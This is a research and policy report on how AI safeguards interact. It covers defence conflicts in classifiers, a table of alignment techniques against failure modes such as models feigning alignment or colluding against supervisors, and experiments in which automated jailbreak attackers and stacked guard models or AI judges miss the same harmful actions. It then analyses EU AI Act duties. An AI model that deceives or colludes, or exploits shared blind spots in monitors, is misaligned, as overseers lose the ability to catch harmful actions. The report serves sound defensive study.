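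For a safety rule, it matters more that Def\Con predicted 5 of the 8 conflicts than how it scored overall, because calling every new pair compatible would have been right 22 times out of 30. All three of Def\Con's mistakes at standard settings were conflicts it failed to predict. In one serious case, pruning, which removes parts of a model to destroy backdoors, cut the resistance that adversarial training had given the model from 77% to 46% on clothing images and from 37% to zero on face images. The researchers suspect that the two safeguards rely on some of the same parameters, which none of the four questions covers. Def\Con still did much better than the older rule, which missed all eight conflicts.

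The method's 90% score on known pairs is weaker evidence than it appears. Duddu and colleagues used earlier studies to refine the method, so those pairs weren't a fresh test. One of the seven successes also depends on classifying a technique that generates private training data as making "local" changes, although they elsewhere describe it as changing all the data. Under that description, question 2 would lead to the wrong answer, and the score would drop to 6 of 8.

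Def\Con also correctly predicts that adversarial training will conflict with the watermark, but for the wrong reason. It predicts that the training will erase the watermark, but Szyller and Asokan found that the watermark survived and resistance to attack fell. A developer who trusted the prediction would know that something was wrong but would check the wrong safeguard.

The overwriting rule in question 2 is also untested. It predicts a conflict for ten pairs in which both safeguards work during training, but the researchers left these pairs out because combining the safeguards would have required non-standard training methods.

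#### Three safeguards at once

Def\Con handles more than two safeguards by breaking the set into pairs and predicting a conflict if any pair conflicts. Duddu and colleagues tried this on sets of three, built from pairs that had already worked together, and reported that three safeguards can be combined effectively. They call the sets illustrations and leave a full evaluation to later work. Because they included only sets they expected to succeed, the test can't show how often Def\Con would miss a conflict among three safeguards.

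The published results also need checking. The text mentions five sets but the table lists six, and two of the six have identical figures for the clothes. Another set combines adversarial training, explanations of the model's answers and a watermark in those answers. Its explanation error on the clothes is 0.96, compared with 0.12 for explanations alone and 0.22 and 0.11 for the two relevant pairs. If 0.96 is right, the three safeguards conflicted even though every pair had passed. But it may well be a misprint, because this watermark changes only some of the answers the model gives and shouldn't affect the explanations.

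These findings all concern classifiers. Only 4 of the 11 safeguards could be used on census data, and language models were left to future work.

### Which alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

Def\Con looks for interference and cannot detect shared failures. Dung and Mai looked for those among seven techniques for alignment, which means making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies train models today:

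- Human feedback trains a model towards answers that people rate highly.
- AI feedback replaces the human raters with an AI that applies written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training lets a weaker supervisor teach a more capable model.

The other four are less established. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal activity, much like the push towards truthfulness described earlier. Scientist AI is a proposed system that gives explanations and answers questions but pursues no goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs to solve, then trains a better AI on the results.

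Dung and Mai asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- **Collusion:** AIs work together against their supervisors.
- **Spread:** training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in general.
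- **Judging:** checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **New situations:** good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Judging | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
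| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three techniques that fit current practice have almost identical rows in the table, so using all of them may add less protection than you would expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering overlap only in the last column, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them.

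These entries are the two researchers' judgements, based on published work and reasoning about how each technique works. For example, they say AI feedback probably wouldn't stop a narrow bad habit from spreading, because it changes a model in much the same way as human feedback. They add that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the models in the original experiment had received AI feedback. The text and the table are also inconsistent in places. In the text, they say iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, which would double its failure conditions from two to four, and they count capability as a failure condition for Scientist AI.

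A "yes" means only that the chance of failure under that condition is more than negligible. Two techniques with identical rows could still fail at different times, so the table gives no value for ρ. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and leave out filters and monitoring, which they think may be useful because they work differently.

### Experiments on language models

Few researchers have measured how safeguards on language models work in combination, and the two experiments described here date from the second half of 2026. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter open model from 2023, and had an automated attacker try to get answers to 100 harmful requests. With no safeguard, the attacker succeeded 74% of the time. A guard model, a separate AI that classifies prompts and answers, cut this to 3%. One other safeguard cut it to 65%, and the remaining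 five made no clear difference.

The six weaker safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the unprotected model several times, the results of those separate runs had a similar average correlation, 0.62, because some requests were easier to get answered than others. After the researchers allowed for this, the average correlation between the weaker safeguards fell from 0.59 to 0.17. Five of the six stopped almost nothing, so comparing them was close to comparing the unprotected model with itself, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether effective safeguards share weaknesses.

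Its results for the combined safeguards are more useful. Wherever the data allowed a comparison, the attacker succeeded against the combined system more often than estimates based on one safeguard at a time had predicted. Those estimates also put the refusal rate for harmless requests at 60%, when the measured rate was 83%. A developer who tested each safeguard separately would have overestimated both the system's safety and its usefulness.

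Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. The test set had 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Yang compared 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in the text of an action, with language models acting as judges. Each safeguard examined the action separately, so they could fail on the same actions but could not interfere with each other.

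| Combination | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges missed the same actions almost five times as often as they would have if their errors were independent (a ρ of about 0.43). Judges from different companies gave no clear advantage over judges from the same one. The rules were slightly less accurate than the second judge but complemented the first much better, because the rules and the first judge tended to miss different actions. Adding more rules lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that a team of three judges had missed. Testing a safeguard alone therefore reveals little about what it adds to a system that already has others.

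Yang does not conclude that rules and judges fail independently. The statistical test for independence was inconclusive, and nobody was adapting attacks to the safeguards, as a real opponent would. The rules also depended heavily on familiar material, and missed 53% of a set of cloud-computing actions they weren't written for. It is unclear why the judges fail together, since the difficulty of the actions explains between 32% and 62% of the excess, depending on the analysis.

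Some of the results also depended on how Yang counted referrals to a human reviewer. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions instead of blocking them. With referrals counted as successes, it missed 1.4% of the harmful actions and was the most accurate of the four judges, but counting them as misses raises the figure to 9.8% and makes its accuracy ordinary. The right figure depends on whether a reviewer is there to stop the action, and the experiment had no human reviewers.

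## What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to consider how the Act's requirements affect one another, and to test each finished system before it goes on sale. It probably doesn't require them to measure how each safeguard affects the others. These duties will take effect in December 2027 for some systems and in August 2028 for others.

A provider is a company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its purpose, such as sorting job applications, scoring people's credit or grading exams. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety check under one of the EU laws listed in Annex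 I. Many medical devices that use AI are in this group.

The requirements for these systems are in Articles 8 to 15, which make up Section 2 of the Act's third chapter. Article 10 covers data quality and bias, Article 11 technical documentation, Article 12 automatic logs, Article 13 information for deployers, Article 14 human oversight, and Article 15 accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under *Article 8 Compliance with the Requirements*, a system must meet all the requirements, and the provider must take its risk management system into account when ensuring that it does.

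Article 9 governs that risk management system. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. Once the AI system is on the market, the provider must also evaluate risks that show up in data from its use. The provider must repeat this process throughout the AI system's life.

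### The interaction clause

Article 9(4) requires risk management measures to give "due consideration" to how the requirements of Section 2 work when a provider applies them together, including any "possible interaction" between them (quoted from *Article 9*, the European Commission's online edition of the text). The aim is to reduce risks more effectively while "achieving an appropriate balance" in how the provider meets the requirements. Although the text refers to measures, in practice the duty falls on the provider.

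The clause predates most of the evidence about language models. It appeared as Article 9(3) in the Commission's original 2021 proposal, with almost the same words about interactions but no stated aim. A second sentence required providers to take account of the state of the art, including harmonised standards. The legislators later dropped that sentence, although Article 8 still refers to the state of the art, and added the words about reducing risks and striking a balance. The added words can be read in two ways. A provider needs to know how large an interaction is if the aim is to reduce risks, but mostly has to make a sensible trade-off if the aim is balance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left Article 9 unchanged.

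Legal scholars have paid the clause little attention. They have mostly argued about which risks are reasonably foreseeable and when a remaining risk is acceptable.

Although the clause literally refers to interactions between requirements, it must cover at least some safeguards, such as a bias correction adopted under Article 10 and a security measure adopted under Article 15. Requirements differ from safeguards in that Article 15, for example, requires robustness, and adversarial training is one way to achieve it. But two legal requirements can affect each other in a running system only through what the provider builds to meet them, and the clause ends by mentioning the measures that fulfil the requirements.

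It is less clear whether the clause covers two safeguards that serve the same article, or a safeguard that no specific article calls for. A narrow reading would exclude both. The drafters used "risk management measures" at the start of the same sentence, so they could have referred to interactions between measures if they had meant all of them.

The argument for a broad reading is that Article 9 is part of Section 2 and requires the provider to adopt measures against every risk it identifies to health, safety or fundamental rights. A content or privacy filter that reduces such a risk therefore helps to fulfil a requirement of the Section, even if no other article mentions filters. I find the broad reading more convincing because, under the narrow one, whether a dangerous clash between safeguards counted would depend on which article the provider had filed each safeguard under.

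Even on the broad reading, Article 9(3) restricts the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A clash between two of the provider's own safeguards easily qualifies, since the provider can change either one, but a clash with a safeguard that a customer adds later may not. Safeguards that protect only the provider's business, such as a watermark against theft, also seem to fall outside the article.

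### Where the requirements clash

The Act's requirements can conflict with each other in several ways, and the two readings of Article 9(4) have different implications for some of these conflicts.

| Clash | Legal basis | Does Article 9(4) cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking for bias with sensitive data, and limiting the use of that data | Articles 10 and 4a | Yes |
| Training for robustness, and accuracy | Article 15 | Yes |
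| Training for robustness, and keeping training data confidential | Article 15, in the same paragraph | Yes on the broad reading, unclear on the narrow one |
| Automated checks, and human oversight | Articles 9 and 14 | Yes |
| Keeping logs, and limiting the storage of personal data | Article 12 and data-protection law | Only on the broad reading |
| Training for robustness, and a watermark against theft | Article 15 and no duty | Probably not |

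The legislators dealt with the first clash in detail. To find out whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group, a provider usually needs to know which applicants belong to that group, but data-protection law heavily restricts the use of such information. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added in 2026 in place of an earlier paragraph in Article 10, allows its use where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider has to meet six conditions:

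- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents access.
- It doesn't pass the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends first.
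- It records why it needed the data and why nothing else would work.

Each condition guards against a side effect of another safeguard, and an inspector can check most of these conditions by looking at records. Article 9(4) contains nothing this specific for any other conflict between safeguards.

The conditions may make later tests harder. Suppose a provider corrects a bias in its hiring tool, deletes the data on ethnicity, and adds a privacy safeguard a year later. Privacy methods sometimes raised fairness risks in Meng and colleagues' experiments, so the provider has good reason to check for bias again, but it would have to obtain the sensitive data a second time and justify doing so. The ban on access by other parties also seems to prevent an outside auditor from repeating the check on the same records, although the auditor could watch the provider do it.

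Logging can also conflict with privacy, but here the Act doesn't list conditions for resolving the conflict. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Logs can contain personal data, and data-protection law still applies under Article 2(7), so a provider has to satisfy both laws. On the narrow reading of Article 9(4), the provider need not consider this conflict, because the limits on storage come from a different law. On the broad reading it must, because privacy is a fundamental right and protecting it is part of risk management under Article 9. The required logs don't have to contain everything a user typed, so a provider could offer a form of zero retention for prompts and still log events, but it would then have less data to search for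 patterns of misuse.

Article 15 contains two of the clashes in the table. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but training that makes a model more robust often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. One sentence in its cybersecurity paragraph also covers both altered inputs that fool a model and attacks on confidentiality. Song and colleagues found that adversarial training defends against altered inputs but makes it easier to tell which images a model was trained on. A provider that uses adversarial training to address altered inputs could therefore undermine its compliance with the confidentiality requirement.

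The clash between automated checks and human oversight is harder to measure. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, override it, and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. An automated check that is nearly always right gives them less reason to look closely. One AI judge in Yang's experiment was either the best of the four or ordinary, depending on whether a human reviewer would have stopped the cases it referred. A provider that tests such a judge without a human reviewer has to guess how many referrals a reviewer would stop, which depends on how carefully busy people read them.

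### Does the Act already require a test?

The argument that the Act requires tests of how safeguards interact starts with Article 9(6), which requires testing to ensure that a system complies with Section 2. That section includes the interaction clause. Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has already set, such as a limit of 2% on the share of attempts to extract personal data that succeed. Customers will use the system with all its safeguards switched on, so a compliance test has to cover them all together.

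Article 9(5) also requires the provider to judge that the relevant residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are both acceptable. A provider probably can't judge the overall risk responsibly by testing safeguards separately. In the experiments by Alotaibi and Ahmed and by Yang, estimates from separate tests made some combinations of safeguards look much safer than they were.

Another purpose of testing under Article 9(6) is to identify "the most appropriate and targeted risk management measures", which requires comparing measures. To find out whether a filter is worth having, a provider would naturally run the system with and without it while leaving the other safeguards in place. This leave-one-out test will also reveal interference and side effects if the provider records all the risks in each run.

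*Recital 64*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this view by saying that measures should be "proportionate and effective". Recitals don't create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. A search for patterns of misuse isn't effective if another safeguard has deleted the records it searches. Some interactions are also easy to foresee now because researchers have published findings about them. For example, a provider that uses adversarial training on personal data would struggle to argue that a privacy risk was unforeseeable in 2027.

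The case that the Act doesn't require such tests starts from the wording of the same article. The drafters wrote that high-risk systems "shall be tested" in Article 9(6) but used "due consideration" in Article 9(4), and a court would normally assume that different words in one article have different meanings. The drafters also used "due consideration" in Article 9(5), for the knowledge and training that a provider can expect its customers to have, and nobody would read that as requiring the provider to test its customers.

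A compliance test also needs to cover only one configuration, the finished system. In the earlier invented example, data leakage was 5% with the privacy filter alone and 12% with the bias correction added. Suppose the provider had set a limit of 15%. The finished system would pass, and the test would not show that the bias correction had more than doubled the leakage. To discover that, the provider would have to run the system without the bias correction, which neither Article 9(6) nor Article 9(8) clearly requires.

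The provider chooses the metrics too. They must be appropriate to the system's purpose, but Article 9(8) doesn't require a metric for every risk that a safeguard might affect. The Mistral model that Meng and colleagues tested after Safe Unlearning would have passed a test that counted only refusals, even though it had become more likely to reveal real email addresses.

Recital 64 also calls for proportionate measures. Some legal scholars argue that the final wording of Article 9 allows a provider to stop when a further precaution would cost more than it saves, though others disagree. If the first group is right, a provider would have to run an interaction test only when it had reason to expect a serious problem.

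These arguments support a duty to test the safeguards together, but not a duty to find out how they affect one another. A provider that tested each safeguard alone but never the complete system would struggle to show compliance. Testing only the complete system, with reasonable metrics and a thoughtful page about possible interactions, would probably be enough to comply.

Article 9(5) could give an authority stronger grounds to ask about interactions, because it requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". In the invented example, leakage of 12% may be under the provider's limit, but if a different bias correction would have kept it near 5%, the provider has not reduced the risk as far as it could. An authority could ask how the provider knows that nothing better was feasible. The provider would need evidence about the interaction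 to answer, even though the Act does not require it to collect that evidence.

No court has settled the matter, and none is likely to soon, because the article doesn't yet apply.

### What the provider has to write down

The documentation duties make the interaction clause somewhat easier to enforce. Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance with Section 2. Annex IV lists its contents, including testing procedures, metrics, signed test reports, a description of the risk management system, and the provider's decisions about trade-offs between technical solutions that meet different requirements. An inspector who finds no mention of interactions in the documentation therefore has a reason to object.

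But the documentation only has to show that the provider did what the articles require. If a provider can meet Article 9(4)'s "due consideration" requirement by judgement alone, the documentation can simply record that judgement. Article 9(4) sets no minimum for the evidence behind it, so a sentence such as "we considered whether the bias correction affects the privacy filter and expect the effect to be small" could be based on a month of experiments or five minutes' thought.

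For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to read that sentence before the system goes on sale. Smaller companies may also have less to write. Small and medium-sized businesses can give the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept, and the European Parliament and Council extended this option to firms somewhat above the usual size limit. The Commission has to design the form, and if it leaves out the line about trade-offs, those companies' files could lose much of their record of how safeguards interact.

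Official guidance has not filled the gap. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, deal only with whether a system counts as high-risk. The Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. The July amendments set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the Act with product-safety laws, but none for guidelines on what Articles 8 to 15 mean.

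Harmonised standards could also define "due consideration" more precisely. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The others, including the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, were still in development.

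### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The missing standards were one reason for the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament and Council also cited delays in setting up the national authorities and the system of outside assessors, and concluded that companies faced a heavier burden than expected. They postponed the requirements for high-risk systems as follows.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
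|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system that is already on the market when the rules would start to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If adding a safeguard counts as a significant design change, a provider who adds one to an older system takes on all the duties of Section 2. The amended article doesn't define a significant change, so a cautious company might put off adding safeguards.

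The larger change for interaction testing concerns products that other safety laws already cover. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to a product if the other law protects people at least as well. It must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, and they must not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission could exempt medical devices from Article 9(4) if it finds that the rules for those devices are equally protective. The device rules address risks created by safeguards more explicitly than the Act does, so an exemption might leave a company with a clearer duty than it had before.

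The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. Instead, the Commission has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery law. These must reflect those in Section 2 and apply by 2 August 2028. Whether makers of industrial robots will have to consider interactions depends on how the Commission carries the clause over. It could copy the words "due consideration" or replace them with something closer to the functional-safety standards that machine builders already use.

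Another amendment could reduce testing. High-risk systems that meet certain conditions under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, now count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This avoids duplicate work, but it also gives assessors less reason to check whether a fairness or privacy safeguard has weakened a system's security.

#### When several companies supply the safeguards

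Szyller and Asokan pointed out that the safeguards on one system may come from different companies. The amended Article 25 partly addresses this. For instance, when a company gives an existing AI system a new, high-risk purpose, it becomes the new provider and takes over the legal duties. The original provider must then supply documentation, describe "known limitations and failure modes", and give targeted technical access for testing where relevant. An original provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses is exempt.

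Companies that supply models or components for a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Breaking either duty can now lead to a fine. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model could use this agreement to ask which safeguards the model already has and which changes would weaken them. It could also ask to test the model with a particular filter turned off. Article 25 doesn't guarantee this access, since it covers only what the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the Act doesn't require interaction tests, a supplier can reasonably refuse to support them.

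### What the Code of Practice adds for general-purpose models

Article 9 doesn't apply to general-purpose models as such. These are models, like Claude Fable 5, that people can use for many tasks. Article 55 separately requires the makers of the most capable ones to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that such models could cause. Makers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant to only a small number of companies.

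Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a cycle of risk assessment in Measure 1.2. A company that has signed the code goes through these steps at least once before it releases a model:

1. It identifies the systemic risks.
2. It analyses each one.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again from step 1.

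Returning to step 1, identification, gives the company a chance to notice that a new safeguard has created a risk that wasn't on the original list. If it went back only to step 2, it would measure the same risks again and check that they had fallen. The cycle also requires the company to assess the model with the new safeguards in place, so it should detect a combination that leaves a systemic risk unacceptably high.

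The cycle doesn't require the company to compare different sets of safeguards. The company can stop as soon as the risks are acceptable, without knowing whether one safeguard has made another nearly useless. The cycle also covers only systemic risks. Signatories always have to consider four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also have to look for others, but an increase in stereotyped answers or leaked email addresses might not be large enough to count as a systemic risk.

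Another weakness of Measure 1.2 is that a company doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". Suppose it tested a classifier in March and adds a new training method in June. The March result is still appropriate only if the new training doesn't affect how well the classifier works. To decide whether to test again, the company would have to know already whether the two interfere, which is what the test would measure.

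Between full assessments, signatories run lighter evaluations at trigger points that they choose and justify. Samwald and colleagues suggest basing the trigger points on time, computing power, stage of development or user access, among other things. They do not list a change of safeguards as an example, but a signatory could choose it as a trigger, which would be an easy way to catch interference early.

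Measure 1.3 comes closer to addressing interference. A signatory has to review its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risks, at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate, for example because safeguards have become or are likely to become "materially less effective". Offering zero data retention on a model whose safeguards rely on searches of stored traffic would plausibly qualify. The measure works well for a clash like this, which somebody can spot in the design documents, but less well for one that appears only in experiments, because the company has no grounds for an early review until it has run them.

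Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, requires safeguards that are appropriate throughout the model's life and that keep systemic risks acceptable, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). A company would breach it if its safeguards undermined each other badly enough or were too weak to begin with, but the measure's opening words don't call for a test to distinguish between these failures.

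In the preamble to the code, Samwald and colleagues write that risk assessment should include, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the architecture of the system around the model and the other software it may become part of, because these can affect how well safeguards work. They also ask signatories to interpret every measure in light of its purpose. The Commission's AI Office could use both passages to argue that a serious assessment covers interactions between safeguards. A company could reply that a preamble about context is a weak basis for requiring hundreds of extra tests.

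Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from model providers, run its own evaluations and request corrections, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Lena objects that the Commission still has to work partly with the companies' own definitions of safety, and that they don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. Following the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would, since only a standard creates a presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

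GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that companies have mostly evaluated biological risks in the standard version of a model, and have paid less consistent attention to trusted access programmes, which give approved users different terms. If such a programme relaxes a filter for vetted biologists, their safeguards differ from those in the standard version, as do those of business customers with zero data retention. Testing the standard version doesn't show how well the remaining safeguards work for either group.

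## What do the draft European standards and the ISO standards for AI add?

The draft European standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, could explain "due consideration" in Article 9(4), but its public parts contain no explicit duty to look for risks that safeguards create. The draft largely follows the structure of ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, which has a separate clause on such risks. No heading in the draft matches that clause, although the duty may appear in the text under another heading.

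### Why the Act leaves the detail to standards

The European Ombudsman traces this division of labour to 1985, when EU product law began to set "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards. An essential requirement states a result to achieve or a hazard to address, but not the method. Article 9 can therefore apply to both a credit-scoring tool and a surgical robot, and engineers can update the methods without an amendment to the Act.

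CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write the AI standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that a company that follows a cited standard can point to a shared method instead of defending its own in detail. They also explain that "shall" in a standard creates a requirement, while "should" only makes a recommendation. A standard saying that providers "should" consider how their safeguards interact would therefore not require them to do so.

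The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), its formal request to the two bodies, requires the standards to take account of "interdependencies" between the requirements in Section 2 of the Act and to reflect them explicitly "to the extent possible". The risk management standard must cover every element of Article 9, including the interaction clause. Where applicable, the standards must also include testing procedures and criteria that an assessor can verify objectively. A standard with such procedures and criteria for interactions would give an assessor much more to check than the words "due consideration" do.

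The request also gives the drafters reasons to do less. It includes the words "to the extent possible", and the standards it covers should reflect the state of the art, which need not include research "still in an experimental stage". Most measurements of interference come from small image classifiers and small language models, so a drafter could reasonably call them experimental. But running a system with and without one filter is ordinary engineering, so it would be harder to exclude as experimental.

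### Where the draft stands

JTC 21 finished a version of prEN 18228 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which helps unions and others take part in the committee's work. The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote, opened on 7 May 2026. The Greek comment period ended on 30 June, according to ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026), but DIN (2026) took comments in Germany until 11 November. Publication is planned for 30 March 2027, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. That is a month after the Commission's request expires, so the Commission may have to extend the request, as it did in 2025 when the work was running late.

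The quality management standard, EN 18286, is a rough guide to how long the remaining steps take. ETUC reports that the draft failed the enquiry, which closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments. JTC 21 revised the draft, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. The Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act before citing it, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October. If prEN 18228 is published on schedule and the Commission's review takes about as long, providers could rely on it from around July 2027, five months before the first high-risk duties apply.

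A shortcut in the approval process could make it harder to add a clause on interactions. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that an AI standard that passes its enquiry can skip the final vote, in which case any comments are held for the next edition. If prEN 18228 passes, a comment about the missing heading may come too late for the first edition. If it fails, as the quality management draft did, the committee will have to revise it anyway and could add the clause then.

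### The missing heading

The contents page in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May draft, matches that of ISO 14971 closely.

| ISO 14971 (2019 edition) | prEN 18228 (May 2026 draft) |
|---|---|
| 4 General requirements for risk management system | 4 Requirements for the risk management system |
| No equivalent heading | 5 Risk management process and AI system life cycle |
| 5 Risk analysis | 6 Risk analysis |
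| 6 Risk evaluation | 7 Risk evaluation |
| No equivalent heading | 8 Testing |
| 7.1 Risk control option analysis | 9.1 Hierarchy of risk control |
| 7.2 Implementation of risk control measures | 9.2 Implementation and verification of risk control measures |
| 7.3 Residual risk evaluation | 9.3 Residual risk evaluation |
| 7.4 Benefit-risk analysis | No equivalent heading |
| **7.5 Risks arising from risk control measures** | **No equivalent heading** |
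| 7.6 Completeness of risk control | 9.4 Completeness of risk control |
| 8 Evaluation of overall residual risk | 10 Evaluation of overall residual risk |
| 9 Risk management review | 11 Risk management review |
| 10 Production and post-production activities | 12 Pre-market and post-market activities |

The drafters also took their definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971, so they almost certainly knew about its clause on risks from control measures. They may have dropped the duty or moved it. The free preview shows the headings of clause 9 but not its text, and the full draft costs at least €173 in Germany.

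Clauses 9.2 and 9.3 both start on page 47, clauses 9.4 and 10 on page 48, and clause 11 on page 49, so everything from verification to overall residual risk takes up about two pages. That leaves no room for a detailed method of testing interactions, but a duty like the one in ISO 14971, which is only a few lines long, would easily fit. Such a duty could also be in clause 9.1.2, on applying the hierarchy of risk control, which takes up about two pages.

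The standards bodies have changed their description of the draft in a way that is a little discouraging. In February, ETUC wrote that the draft set out methods for judging whether "a given set of risk management measures" could achieve an acceptable level of risk. Judging a set of safeguards together is close to what Article 9(4) seems to require. ETUC also mentioned that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The scope in the May draft doesn't mention these methods and refers only to controlling risks and monitoring "the effectiveness of the controls". The methods may still be in the draft, since a scope is only a summary.

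*Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), by VDE, a German engineering association that advises companies on the Act, divides the risk management process into seven stages. None is a check for risks that the safeguards themselves create. But the article is short and predates the May draft, so this omission is weak evidence.

#### The table that links clauses to the law

Annex ZA of the draft, which is also missing from the preview, should show how the drafters dealt with Article 9(4). The Commission requires every harmonised standard to have an annex that links its clauses to provisions of the Act and names any relevant requirements that the standard doesn't fully cover. A company gets the presumption of compliance only for what the standard covers.

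If the annex lists Article 9(4) as covered but the clauses it points to never mention interactions, a provider could follow those clauses without ever thinking about interactions and still have a good argument that it had given them due consideration. The standard would then have weakened the duty in practice. If the annex instead lists Article 9(4) as not covered, the provider has to show compliance by some other means, and an authority can ask what it did. For interaction testing, listing the article as not covered would be better than claiming coverage that the clauses don't provide.

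The Commission should catch an empty claim when it reviews the standard. Bisconti and Galisai add that independent consultants examine the annex during drafting. They also say that a vague link to the law weakens the presumption of conformity and makes litigation more likely.

### Testing and overall residual risk

Unlike ISO 14971, the draft has a separate clause on testing, about three pages long. The clause covers the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and the monitoring and reporting of tests. VDE says testing is meant to find critical risks early and to check that the system is stable and stays within set limits.

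The draft's definitions, which are public, allow interaction tests but don't require them. A "test item" can be a single software component or a whole system, and a test plan can cover one item or a set. A provider could therefore plan to compare several combinations of safeguards or to test each filter alone. "Verification" is defined broadly enough that the evidence can come from a test, an inspection, a calculation or a review of documents. If clause 9.2 only requires a provider to verify its safeguards, reading the design documents may be enough. Szyller and Asokan's experiments showed that such a review can miss conflicts.

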